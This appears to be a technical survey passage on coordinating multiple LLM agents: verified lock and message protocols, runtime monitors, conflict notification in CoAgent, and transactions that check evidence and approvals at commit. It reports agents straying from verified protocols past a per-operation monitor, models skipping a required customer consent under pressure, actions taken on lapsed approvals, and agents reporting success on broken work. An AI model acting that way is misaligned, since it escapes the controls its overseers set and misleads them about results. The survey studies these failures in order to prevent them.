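DEVELOPER:  acquire(REPO);          acquire(BUILD_SERVER);  release both
CI_RUNNER:  acquire(BUILD_SERVER);  acquire(REPO);          release both
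```

The counterexample needs only two steps.

| Step | REPO held by | BUILD_SERVER held by |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | nobody |
| Developer acquires REPO | developer | nobody |
| CI runner acquires BUILD_SERVER | developer | CI runner |

The developer now needs BUILD_SERVER and the CI runner needs REPO, and neither will release the lock it holds. If releasing both locks counts as one step, the model has thirteen reachable states, and the agents are stuck in only this one. If either agent gets both locks before the other starts, both finish normally.

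In the repaired protocol, the developer takes and releases only REPO, and the CI runner only BUILD_SERVER, so neither waits for one lock while holding the other. Another standard fix is for both agents to take REPO first, so that whichever comes second waits without holding either lock. That fix is better if the developer needs the build server while holding the repository, but TLC can't determine whether it does because the model doesn't specify what a build requires.

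Xia and colleagues ran the faulty protocol nine times, and none of the runs deadlocked. The protocol met every objective with no injected faults, 79.2 percent with one and 70.8 percent with two. The repaired protocol met every objective at all three levels. The difference can't be attributed to the locks alone, because the faulty protocol also had a reviewer that quit after three approvals, even though a failed build could send a developer back for another review.

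### Covering choices the agents have not made

A reviewer agent may approve a draft or send it back, and nobody can be sure which it will do. PlusCal expresses this with an *either/or* branch:

```
either  send(approve);
or      send(revise);
end either;
```

The branch lists the reviewer's options without probabilities. TLC explores each option together with every possible order of the other agents' steps. Even if the reviewer rejects only one draft in 1,000, TLC explores what follows a rejection. The result therefore holds for any policy that picks from the listed options, including a random one, and still holds if a different model takes over as reviewer. It doesn't cover unlisted options, such as the reviewer rewriting the draft itself.

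Another benchmark task shows why the unlikely branch matters. Four researcher agents, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. In the first version of the protocol, the analyst handled one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC returned a 97-step trace in which the reviewer then sent back one researcher's section. The researcher asked for new figures and waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. A trial in which the reviewer approved everything would not have revealed this deadlock.

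In the repaired version, the analyst keeps accepting requests until every researcher is done. The reviewer could also quit too early, which required a second repair. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

### Results on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 design protocols for 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Thirty protocols (62.5 percent) passed TLC on the first attempt, and the other eighteen passed after one to four repairs. Only four of the sixteen protocols for hard tasks passed on the first attempt.

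All nine tasks that used locks but no messages passed at the first attempt. Taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known way to prevent deadlock, and the model did it reliably. Messages caused most of the failures. Twenty of the 29 failed attempts were deadlocks. In seven of these, an agent waited only for one message when a different one might arrive instead, and in six, a coordinating agent stopped before the others had finished retrying.

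Five more attempts failed because TLC ran out of time, and these weaken the claim that all 48 protocols passed. The repair for a timeout was to lower the limit on queued messages or simplify how agents retry in the model, while the running agents kept the full retry behavior. In a later test with the default limit of three messages, TLC still couldn't finish checking one hard manufacturing task within 300 seconds, so that task's earlier pass presumably relied on a lower limit or a simpler model. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying a model can remove behavior the task needed.

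The four properties also don't cover whether the locks achieve their purpose. If the agents in the refund shop lock the balance during each call but not between calls, their protocol satisfies all four properties, but the shop can still pay out 120. To catch this, someone has to add the balance to the model, along with the rule that payouts never exceed 100. TraceFix deliberately leaves such task rules out.

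### Running the verified protocols

TLC checks only the PlusCal processes, so Xia and colleagues also tested what happens when agents use them. They ran all 48 tasks under four arrangements, with two small OpenAI models, zero to two injected faults and three repetitions, for 3,456 runs in total. The table gives the results for the stronger model, GPT-5-mini. *Livelock* means that agents keep acting without making progress.

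| Arrangement | What guides or limits the agents | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | protocol in the prompt; monitor rejects undeclared operations | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | protocol in the prompt; no check against the topology | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | a program handles all locks and messages for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | a shared chat room, with no locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

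This comparison is better evidence about enforcement than about verification, because the first three arrangements all start from a verified protocol. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, the monitored and mediator arrangements lost about 15 points of average completion, while the other two lost 30 to 36. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the verified protocol. But the prompt-only agents had the protocol too, so enforcement seems a better explanation.

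A separate experiment isolated the effect of verification by comparing a protocol that had failed TLC with one that had passed on each of fifteen tasks, under the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1 percent) with protocols that had failed TLC and in 19 of 135 (14.1 percent) with protocols that had passed. The gap was widest when injected faults forced agents to retry. It was clear on tasks where TLC had found a deadlock, but results were mixed on tasks where TLC had run out of time.

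### Agents that depart from the verified order

The monitor checks each operation separately. It rejects a message on an undeclared channel, but it accepts declared operations in any order. Suppose the two-lock protocol has been repaired so that both agents take REPO first. If the CI runner still takes BUILD_SERVER first, the monitor allows it because the runner is permitted to use that lock, and the deadlock can return. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8 percent in the monitored runs to such departures. Agents often strayed from the protocol, since the monitor rejected 1,354 operations in the 432 monitored runs with GPT-5-mini. Newer and larger models may follow the steps more closely.

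Xia and colleagues say on their project page that the most immediate next step is to add a program counter for each agent. The counter would record how far the agent has got in its process, and the monitor would reject any operation that doesn't come next. TLC would then have explored every sequence of coordination steps the agents could take, provided that the real locks and channels behave as they do in the model and the queues stay within the model's limits.

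Similar controls already exist for single agents. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) offers a model only the tools allowed at the current step. Sikaroudi tested it on an airline's rule that the customer must say "yes" before any change to a booking, using simulated customers who pressed the agent to skip the question. When the rule was only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 broke it in 29 of 128 runs and GPT-4.1 in 13 of 50. When the tools were withheld until the customer said "yes", neither model broke it. The design partly guaranteed this result, because the same check for a "yes" both released the tools and scored the runs. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), a model tries to skip a required check in a verified plan. The runtime blocks the call and lists the available actions, and the model corrects itself.

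Strict control can also keep agents from finishing. The mediator had the lowest deadlock rate in the TraceFix trials but met all objectives in fewer than half its runs, because it had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Sikaroudi found a much smaller effect. Haiku passed 105 runs with the restriction and 112 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In most of the runs that only the unrestricted agent passed, the restricted agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human.

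### Runs that never finish

A program counter wouldn't stop a team from following its protocol forever without finishing. TraceFix doesn't check liveness, because requiring every run to end would rule out correct protocols, such as one that lets a reviewer keep rejecting a draft. A protocol can therefore pass every check and still livelock, so the 14.1 percent may include failures that TLC didn't check for. TLC's deadlock check also detects only states in which no agent can move, so it misses two agents that block each other permanently while a third keeps polling for messages.

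*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which an analysis agent and a verification agent kept passing work back and forth with no way to exit. One run cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. A deadlock check would not have caught this loop, because some agent could always act.

Their analyzer, APSIS, finds such loops without exploring states. It turns the workflow's code into a graph and searches for known patterns, such as a cycle with no exit or parallel steps that write to one shared variable with no rule for merging the results. On a benchmark of 135 buggy workflows and their fixes, it found 84 percent of the bugs, and 91 percent of its reports were correct. It takes less than a second per workflow and needs no hand-written model, but because it misses some bugs, a clean report doesn't guarantee that a workflow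 is correct. It also can't determine whether agents will ever take a cycle's exit.

### Deadlock freedom by construction

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a prompted workflow can never guarantee compliance, because the model samples every control decision. It proposes writing loops, branches and ordering in ordinary code and calling the model only where the task needs judgment. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, apply this idea to teams and prove that the resulting programs don't deadlock.

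A message sequence chart draws each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. Bollig and colleagues designed a small language for describing such charts. The designer writes one workflow for the whole team, using messages, local actions, branches and loops. Model calls, tool calls and human approvals are all local actions, and the proof assumes only the type of value each one returns. Each branch or loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which way to go.

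A procedure called *projection* then derives a separate program for each agent by keeping only that agent's part. A message from A to B becomes a send in A's program and a matching receive in B's, so the designer can't write one and forget the other.

Choices require extra messages between agents. Suppose A tosses a coin and starts another round each time it gets heads, and B must perform one step per round. B can't see the coin, so it can't know how many steps to take. Projection therefore adds a control message at each decision, in which A tells B whether to continue. It adds similar messages for every branch and loop, so that all the agents that may take part in what follows know what was decided.

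Any partial run of the projected programs can be extended to a complete one. Bollig and colleagues proved this by induction on the structure of the workflow and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Because the proof doesn't rely on a state search, the result holds for any number of agents and any queue length. The projected programs also run as ordinary code that calls a model only inside an action, so the model can't take the coordination steps in the wrong order, whereas under TraceFix it could.

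The proof assumes that every loop eventually ends. It doesn't cover a model call that never returns or a scheduler that never gives some agent a turn. The language also has no locks, so two actions that take locks in external tools could still block each other. The theorem doesn't protect shared data either. If two agents check the refund balance and pay at the same time, the workflow is valid and free of deadlock but can still pay out 120. The designer can prevent this by having B wait for a message that A sends after paying. Projection preserves that order, but the designer has to notice that it is needed.

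A language model can also write the global workflow while the system is running. In a small test, models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents, with a special rule for division by zero. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten trials, and all ten ran to completion, but only six gave the right answer. The other four applied the zero rule to one part of the expression instead of the whole. GPT-4o mini and two small open models produced no valid workflow in up to eight attempts per trial, and the system rejected every draft before running it.

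### Guards that depend on what other agents did

Projection tells agents which branch to take, but the agent that makes the choice may need facts from elsewhere. Suppose one agent tests a code change while another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. An earlier pass should no longer count if a later test failed or the code has changed. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, lets the designer attach such a condition to a branch as a *guard*. For the tests, the main part of the guard is

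(status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) **S** (status = passed).

The **S** stands for "since". The formula is true if the tests passed at some point and have neither failed nor restarted since then. The result must also be for the version now up for merging. The committer evaluates both conditions at the tester's latest *visible* event, which is the latest one that happened before the decision in Lamport's sense, through some chain of messages.

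Each agent counts the events of every other agent that are visible to it and records whether each part of the guard was true at the latest one. It attaches these records to its messages, and the receiver keeps whichever entries are newer. An agent can evaluate the "since" formula without the full history, because the formula is true now if the status is "passed", or if it was true at the tester's previous event and the status is neither "failed" nor "pending". Bollig proved, again in Lean, that this local calculation always agrees with the formula's definition. In the code-review example, the monitor took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

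The guard can still approve a bad merge if a later test fails but the report hasn't yet reached the committer, because the latest result the committer can see is a pass. The theorem still holds, since it concerns only results that had reached the committer. If the tester wrote its status to a shared store, a runtime that rechecks the committer's reads at commit, as Khan's optimistic L1 runtime does, would catch any failure already recorded there.

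### Small models and large teams

Exhaustive search gets harder very quickly as a team grows, a problem called *state explosion*. In the simplest TraceFix scenario, where agents share one lock each and send no messages, TLC found 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and about 2.1 million with seven. Each added agent multiplied the number of states by roughly eight. At that rate, ten agents would have about a billion states, and a hundred, which Kimi Agent Swarm can coordinate, would have around 10⁹⁰.

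Researchers therefore often check a small team and hope the result holds for a large one. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a protocol from computer hardware that lets agents keep local copies of a shared document and marks a copy invalid when another agent changes the original. With three agents and one document, TLC explored about 2,400 states and found no violation of rules such as "no two agents hold modified copies at once". Parakhin expects the rules to hold for ten agents but doesn't claim they do, and concedes that four or five agents might reveal new problems.

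Even the result for three agents is hard to rely on, because the printed specification doesn't match it. The specification sets a limit of 3 on how stale an agent's copy may become, but under the printed rules a single agent can exceed it by reading five times in a row. Parakhin also reports that two agents can end up with modified copies if taking ownership no longer invalidates the other copies. Under the printed rules this can't happen, because the write step invalidates them anyway.

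Khan encountered the same growth. The largest completed search covered 9.3 million states, with two agents, one memory cell and at most three operations. With three agents and a limit of six or nine operations, TLC explored more than 150 million states in ten minutes and found no violation, but it did not finish the search.

A counterexample from a small model remains valid for a larger team, since the extra agents can stay idle. But finding no counterexample in a small model doesn't show that a larger team is safe, because some failures need more agents. Suppose agent A takes lock 1 and then lock 2, B takes 2 and then 3, and C takes 3 and then 1. Any two of them can always finish when the third isn't running. If A holds lock 1 and B holds lock 2, B can take lock 3, finish and release lock 2 for A. With all three running, each can hold one lock and wait forever for the next. A ring of ten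 agents and ten locks built the same way deadlocks only when all ten agents take part, so checking any nine would find no deadlock.

TraceFix avoids this problem because it checks the same named agents that will later run, at most seven in its benchmark. It limits queued messages and counters instead. Xia and colleagues raised the message limit from three to five and then seven on their five hard tasks with the most channels. Four passed at every limit, and the fifth was the manufacturing task that timed out. They don't claim that a limit of three is enough for every protocol.

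A mathematical proof can cover every team size. It needs an *inductive invariant*, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the property being proved. Finding one used to take an expert a long time, but AI agents can now do much of the work. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which coding agents propose an invariant, use TLC's counterexamples to correct it, and then write a proof that the TLA+ proof system checks. One specification proved this way, for a disk queue in TLC itself, is 1,567 lines long and had no earlier proof. To cover teams of any size, a designer would have to write the protocol for *n* interchangeable agents, whereas TraceFix writes a separate process for each named agent.

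## The case for letting agents judge and repair conflicts

Lyu and colleagues base their case on the canary failure described earlier. Agent A repaired services left on a bad image while agent B copied the image of one of those services, geo, into a new canary. The table compares the measured run with the two serial orders.

| Order | What A finds when it lists the cluster | Image B copies | Canary's final image |
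|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes, then B starts | three bad services | good | good |
| B finishes, then A starts | three bad services and a bad canary | bad | good, because A repairs it |
| Measured run | three bad services | bad | bad |

Neither serial order gives the measured result because the conflict graph has a cycle. A listed the cluster before B added to it, so A must come first, but B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must also come first.

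Agents in Claude Code's agent teams are prompted to work on separate files. A and B already wrote to separate objects, but the fault came from what they had read.

The failure would also have triggered no alarm until the next release window sent live traffic to the canary, because the canary had no running copies yet. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged that it was not part of the incident A had to fix.

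### Informing the agent instead of stopping it

A database handles a conflict from outside the transaction, by making the transaction wait or discarding its work, because ordinary program code can't determine whether a conflict matters or repair its own effects. Lyu and colleagues think a language model can often do both. If another agent adds a line to a log file that the model read an hour ago, the model can recognize that its plan doesn't depend on that line and carry on. If geo's image changes, B can recognize that only one field of the canary depended on it and correct that field.

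They therefore want concurrency control to be advisory. The runtime reports a possible conflict, and the agent decides what to do about it.

Their second reason concerns the cluster more than the model. Optimistic control holds writes back until commit, but agent A must see how its repair affects the running cluster before it can continue debugging, and a live cluster has no spare copy for testing the repair. So writes must take effect immediately, and the system needs some way to reverse them later.

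### Why notifying everyone can loop forever

The obvious design is to let all agents write freely and notify each one whenever a value it has read changes. Lyu and colleagues show with a small example that this can run forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 16. Agent A must set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B must set *y* to half of *x*. If A goes first, the result is *x* = 8 and *y* = 4. If B goes first, it is *x* = 4 and *y* = 8. When both run at once, both read 16:

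| Step | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 16 |
| Both agents write | 8 | 8 |
| Both respond to the other's write | 4 | 4 |
| Both respond again | 2 | 2 |
| Both respond again | 1 | 1 |

Better judgement would not help, because each agent already responds correctly to what it has just learned, and each response makes the other agent's last write wrong.

Responding one at a time doesn't help either. Suppose A reads *y* as 16 and writes 8 to *x*, and only then does B read *x* and write 4 to *y*. The values now match the serial order "A, then B", so the result is correct. But when A learns that *y* is now 4, it overwrites that result by setting *x* to 2, and the run continues.

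The same pattern can occur in code. *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) describes a program that should apply a discount exactly once, in either its pricing module or its checkout module. If two agents each add the discount, customers get it twice. If each agent then learns of the other's edit and removes its own, customers again get no discount.

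*Global Coherence* (2026) reports a case in which the repair did end but removed far more than it needed to. Each agent matched terms between one pair of vocabularies, and the merged matches sometimes contradicted one another. The runtime sent every contradiction to all the agents involved, and each agent dropped its own match. They removed 47 matches to resolve nine contradictions, although one well-chosen removal per contradiction would have been enough. The average accuracy score (F1) fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

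### An order fixed at launch

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, avoids the loop by ranking the agents before they start. The final result must match a serial run in that order. Their protocol, Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order, has one rule each for reads, writes and notifications.

A read returns the value the agent would have seen at its place in the order, given the writes made so far. Suppose A is ranked before B, and B has already written *y* = 8 when A reads *y*. A still gets 16, because B's write comes later in the order. If the data are easy to copy, the runtime keeps a copy after each write and reads from the right one. If they aren't, as with a list of running containers, it can store the output of the read instead. Some reads, such as an arbitrary database query, have to run on the live system, so the runtime first undoes the writes of agents later in the order.

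A write takes effect immediately, even if it arrives out of order. Suppose B sets a configuration value to 5, and A, which ranks earlier, then sets it to 3. B's value would have replaced A's in a serial run, so the runtime records A's write in the history and leaves the live value at 5.

That shortcut works only when the later write ignores the old value. If B uses a tool that doubles a service's copies from two to four, and A then adds one, the correct serial result is six, because A's addition comes before B's doubling. The runtime undoes the doubling and adds A's copy, and then the doubling has to be repeated. In their overview, Lyu and colleagues write that the runtime reapplies the doubling, but in their account of the implementation, it notifies B, which decides whether to retry. In the second version, the result also depends on the model making the right decision.

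Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones. When an earlier agent A writes something that a later agent B has read, the runtime adds a message with the new value to B's context before B's next step. B can then keep, change or withdraw its work. If B has already finished, the message reopens its task. B's writes do not notify A, so in the halving example A sets *x* to 8, B corrects *y* to 4, and both stop.

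Lyu and colleagues replayed the canary case under this protocol with A ranked first. When A repaired geo, the runtime notified B of the new image. B reread geo, worked out that only the canary's image was affected, and changed that image with one call. The canary's label and routing entry did not change.

The opposite ranking would also lead to a correct result, but A would have to make a harder judgement. B's copy of the bad image would then be correct given B's place in the order, and the runtime would notify A that a canary had appeared in the list it had read. A would have to treat the canary as a fourth service to repair. In the measured run, A saw the canary in its closing check and left it alone.

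### Tools that can undo themselves

Undoing a write often requires information that the write destroys, such as the contents of a deleted database. CoAgent therefore requires each reversible tool to have three parts. The first saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a dump of the database before a deletion. The second performs the operation, and the third is a script that restores the earlier state. Tools that no script can reverse, such as payments, must wait until all earlier agents have committed.

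Each tool must also declare its *footprint*, the objects it reads and writes, because the runtime uses footprints to decide which agents to notify. Agents normally work through a command line, which doesn't declare footprints. In CoAgent, a separate agent called the ToolSmith builds the tools. It may inspect the system but not change it. A working agent describes the command it wants, and the ToolSmith returns a tool with a footprint and, where possible, an undo script.

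In a test on 71 cluster-repair tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools, and all 12 that wrote to the cluster had a working undo script. Agents using these tools passed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the tool list, which worked as a checklist of past faults, so the result provides little evidence about concurrency, though it does show that agents can work under the restriction. But a language model now writes the footprints, and if it omits an object that a command reads, no notification about that object will arrive.

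### The proof and its three assumptions

Lyu and colleagues prove a property they call *notified serializability*. A run has it if, notifications included, it behaves like an interleaving in which every read returned the correct value for its place in the order, and that interleaving in turn is equivalent to a serial run. The proof assumes three things about the agents:

- **Each agent succeeds when it works alone.** If it starts from a state that suits its task, it finishes and does what it should. Whoever sets the tasks must make sure that every serial order gives each agent such a start.
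- **Each agent keeps to the tools.** It touches shared state only through registered tools, within their declared footprints, and takes in every notification before its next action.
- **Each agent repairs itself correctly.** When a notification arrives, it recognizes whether the change undermines its plan, and rewrites exactly the operations that depended on the old value.

The argument starts from an imaginary run in which every read and write happens once, at its agent's place in the order, and every read returns the final correct value. The real run contains extra events because the runtime undoes some writes and agents correct others. The proof has to show that these extra events cancel out.

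When a write arrives out of order, the runtime applies the write rule to restore the value that the launch order would have produced. Once all agents have finished and no notification is pending, each object therefore holds the value it would have if the agents had made their writes in launch order. For reads, the proof relies on the third assumption. An agent that repairs itself correctly ends up having done what it would have done if it had read the new value initially.

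The standard graph test then applies to the imaginary run. Every arrow in its graph points from an agent to one launched later, so the graph has no cycle and the launch order is an equivalent serial order.

The theorem describes the system after everything has settled. One-way notifications also let it settle. The first agent never receives any, so it finishes. The second can then receive no new ones, so it finishes too, and so on up the order. Before then, the live system can pass through states that no serial run contains, such as a canary that stays on a bad image for a few seconds.

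### Ten contended workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five test tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office, and five from AIOpsLab, which has repair tasks on real clusters. Neither benchmark has agents that compete for the same data, so the researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each of the ten. They ran every pair ten times under each method, and a run passed only if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

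Without coordination, 13 percent of trials passed. CoAgent came within 5 percent of the serial runs' correctness and was about 1.4 times as fast. Locking and optimistic control also raised correctness sharply, so CoAgent's advantage over them is mainly efficiency.

In five of CoAgent's hundred trials, the notification arrived and the agent wrongly decided that it didn't matter. Those five account for the gap.

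### How often the agent has to be right

Two agents with one planned conflict need to make few judgements, but a larger team working for hours would need to make many. If each judgement had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of judging all of twenty notifications correctly would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the 5 percent is a rate per trial, and a trial can include several notifications. With three per trial, the error rate per notification would be about 1.7 percent, and an agent would handle all twenty notifications correctly about 71 percent of the time. Errors may also cluster in certain kinds of conflict, so many runs would have none. But the 5 percent is a rough estimate. Five failures in a hundred trials are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent, and the hundred trials repeat only ten pairs of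 tasks. Every pair also contained a real conflict, so the trials measure how often an agent misses a conflict that matters, but not how well it recognizes one after dismissing fifty that don't.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the model rather than the protocol, and expect it to shrink with stronger models or targeted training. That is a fair reply, since they used DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model, and the best current models are much stronger. But to handle twenty notifications without error 95 percent of the time, an agent can misjudge only about one in 400.

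Other experiments test parts of the same assumption. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote code that used helper functions from Django, a web framework, while a scripted change altered those functions. Without any information about the change, the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. An accurate message about the change rescued 82 percent of the runs, and 93 percent where the two changes merged without a textual conflict. But these agents learned of the change before they wrote any code, so they had no earlier work to repair and their task was easier than B's.

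Repairing a plan halfway through seems to be harder. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which something changes midway and ruins the original plan. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35 percent. Nobody told the agents about the change, and many kept acting on the old state. Others noticed the change but misdiagnosed it, or adapted and never checked the result. A notification should help to prevent the first kind of failure, but would probably help less with the others.

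*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies which parts of its earlier work an agent keeps when a user changes their mind. Suppose an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating, and the user now wants to be near the airport. The rating rule hasn't changed, but the list it was applied to has, so the list filtered by rating is out of date too. Models that judged each step separately often got such cases wrong. In a synthetic test, GPT-4o kept stale results 30 times across 188 cases. When GPT-4o only had to classify the user's change, and a program traced the consequences through recorded dependencies, the combined system kept no stale results.

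The models in that study are old, and a CoAgent agent can consult its whole history instead of a single step. Still, the study suggests dividing the work differently, with the model judging what changed and software working out what follows from the change. CoAgent could currently do only part of this, because it records which objects each tool call touched but not which earlier reads influenced a later write through the model's reasoning.

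How agents receive notifications also matters. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents separate requests that affected the same code. When agents had to check for messages themselves, they left about a third of them unread. CoAgent avoids this problem by putting each notification into the agent's context.

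Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the proof. When agents taking turns could see the history of each other's edits, the share of handovers in which one overwrote the other's work rose from 15 to 30 percent. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook another agent's edit for a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as existing behavior and built on it. The proof holds only if a notified agent acts as though it had read the new value from the start, but these agents treated the same code differently depending on whether they knew another agent had just changed it.

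### What survives a misjudgement

Suppose B gets the notification about geo's image and decides it doesn't matter. Strictly, the theorem then guarantees nothing, because one of its assumptions is false. But much of the proof doesn't depend on that assumption, and those parts still hold as long as the footprints and undo scripts are correct and the agents use only the tools.

The runtime still puts all writes to each object in launch order, and notifications still can't form a cycle. Agents ranked before B never see its writes or receive notifications from it, so those agents, taken by themselves, still match a serial run. Agents ranked after B read its mistaken result as the correct value for their place in the order and build on it.

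B's own work loses its guarantee. A's three repairs remain in place, the canary stays on the bad image, and both agents report success, just as they did without coordination. A mandatory check at commit, like the one in Khan's optimistic runtime, would have rejected B's work regardless of how B judged the notification.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) look for a position between the two in *Tracking State Footprints*. They agree that agents can repair conflicts by understanding them, but argue that guarantees have to come from deterministic software because any model can make mistakes. In their proposal, the agent repairs the conflict, and the orchestrator (the program that assigns work to the agents) accepts the result only if it satisfies the application's rules.

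The canary would need only one such rule, that its image must match geo's. A program can check that instantly and would catch B's mistake. Unlike serializability, this works only if somebody has written the rule beforehand. Mraz and colleagues leave open when the orchestrator should let an agent attempt a repair and when it should roll the work back.

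## The case for transactions that cover evidence, authority and outside effects

A program can check that a canary's image matches geo's because both values are in one cluster, but many of the facts an agent relies on are kept outside its database by other organizations. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent. Before placing an order, the agent reads the stock level, fetches the supplier's certificate, applies the company's spending policy and confirms that a manager has approved. While it reasons, the certifying body revokes the certificate, and the agent then submits the order. Nobody else has changed the stock rows, so the database finds no conflict and commits the order, and the company has bought from a supplier that is no longer certified.

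The commit is serializable because serializability concerns reads and writes inside the database, and the revocation happened outside it. Comparing checksums wouldn't detect the revocation either, because the issuer revoked the certificate without changing the file the agent read.

He and Yu would widen the transaction to include such evidence. Other researchers would widen it to include permissions, as well as emails and payments, which no database can roll back.

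### One moment at which everything holds

He and Yu call their strict guarantee *cognitive serializability*. Committed transactions must match some serial order, as before, and each must have one moment during its commit when everything the agent was shown still holds, including documents, policies and permissions as well as database rows. For a document, the system separately tracks whether its content is unchanged and whether its issuer still treats it as the current version. The purchasing order passes the content check but fails the check for the current version.

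The strict guarantee rejects an order after any change to what the agent saw, even a harmless one, much like the version checks that Zheng and colleagues tested. For this reason, He and Yu also define a weaker guarantee, which can still allow the order if a rule registered in advance accepts it against all the current values together.

A system needs to check changes to exposure and the cap together, because an order can fit within the cap after either change alone but exceed it after both. Suppose a company has an exposure of 20 to one supplier and a cap of 100, and an agent proposes an order of 60. If the exposure rises to 35, the order brings the total to 95, which is still below the cap. If the cap falls to 85 instead, the order also fits, because the total is 80. If both happen, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 85, but a system that checked each change separately would still approve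 the order.

The weaker guarantee ensures that the order is acceptable now, but the agent might have chosen a different order if it had seen the new values.

### A sealed record and a short lock

In He and Yu's design, trusted software sits between the agent and all its sources, and logs every value it passes on. The software keeps all of these values without determining which ones influenced the model, and the agent can't remove any. When the agent proposes an order, the software adds the exact change to be made, the policy the agent was shown and a list of the outside parties that must vouch for something. It then seals the record with a hash and a signature, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.

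The system locks nothing while the agent reasons. Once it has the sealed record, it commits in four steps:

1. It takes all the local locks it needs, in a fixed order, before reading anything they protect.
2. It asks each outside issuer for a reservation, a signed promise that a particular fact won't change until this one order is durable (safely stored on disk).
3. It compares the current values with the record, or applies the joint rule if the weaker guarantee is in force.
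4. It writes the order and a receipt in a single database transaction, and releases the locks only when that transaction is durable.

If the system checked the certificate and then committed without a reservation, the issuer could revoke the certificate between the two steps. A reservation requires the issuer to postpone the revocation until the order is durable. An expiry date can't replace the reservation, because an issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires.

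He and Yu allow three alternatives to a reservation. The authoritative record can live in the same database as the order, the issuer can take part in a joint commit, or the issuer can guarantee validity for a fixed period. The last option requires proven limits on clock error and commit duration.

The proof resembles the one for two-phase locking. Each transaction has a *lock point*, the moment it acquires its last lock or reservation. If T comes before U in some conflict, T released the contested lock before U could acquire it, so T's lock point is earlier. Every arrow in the conflict graph therefore points from an earlier lock point to a later one, and the graph can't contain a cycle. When all the inputs are in the database, validation reduces to the ordinary optimistic check of a read set, as in Khan's runtime. The design by He and Yu extends this check to a much wider read set, parts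 of which belong to other organizations.

### Twenty-eight tests, one of them doubtful

He and Yu built two versions of a prototype on PostgreSQL and ran 28 scenarios a hundred times each, with simulated agents. In seven of the scenarios, the agent's inputs changed or went missing. The others included altered records, duplicate submissions and reused reservations. Ordinary serializable PostgreSQL committed the order every time an issuer replaced a certificate, the policy changed or someone withdrew the agent's authority. The strict version of the prototype rejected all of these orders. He and Yu report that both versions handled all 28 scenarios correctly.

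One result contradicts this. In that scenario, the agent orders 60 units while the exposure rises from 20 to 45 and the cap falls from 100 to 80. The order would bring the total to 105, and elsewhere in the paper He and Yu use the same numbers as an example of an order that the system must refuse. Yet they report that the weaker version accepted it in every run, and the reason they give is that 60 + 45 ≤ 80. Either they described the test wrongly or the prototype approved an order that put the total 25 over the cap.

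This doesn't affect the strict guarantee, which rejected the order, but it casts doubt on the main advantage claimed for the weaker one. The weaker version was supposed to commit more transactions without admitting an invalid order. When a fifth of transactions had inputs that changed, its commit rate was 92.8 percent, compared with 80.1 percent for the strict version.

The protocol added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to a commit, compared with a simulated reasoning time of 1.4 seconds. The issuers in this test were on the same fast local network as the database, and the time itemized for reservations covers only signature checks. A real certifying body might take much longer to reply, and the system would hold its local locks while it waited. Even so, the delay would probably be small compared with a minute of reasoning.

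### Approvals that lapse before the agent acts

Permissions can change while everything they apply to stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a software deployment under a single approval, which the owner then revokes. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a version check passes and the deployment goes ahead.

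Santos-Grueiro examined seventeen security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In five, an approval was still accepted after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script had been rewritten. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. Most of these failures therefore had nothing to do with timing, but checking at commit that a still-valid approval covers the exact action would catch both kinds.

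That check has to treat each approval as a whole. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. After the ticket moves to version 8, the manager approves the change again, then withdraws the second approval. A check that looked separately for a live approval and for an approval of version 8 would find both, although the live approval covers only version 7. In Santos-Grueiro's system, every piece of evidence identifies the approval it belongs to, so the system can't combine evidence from different approvals.

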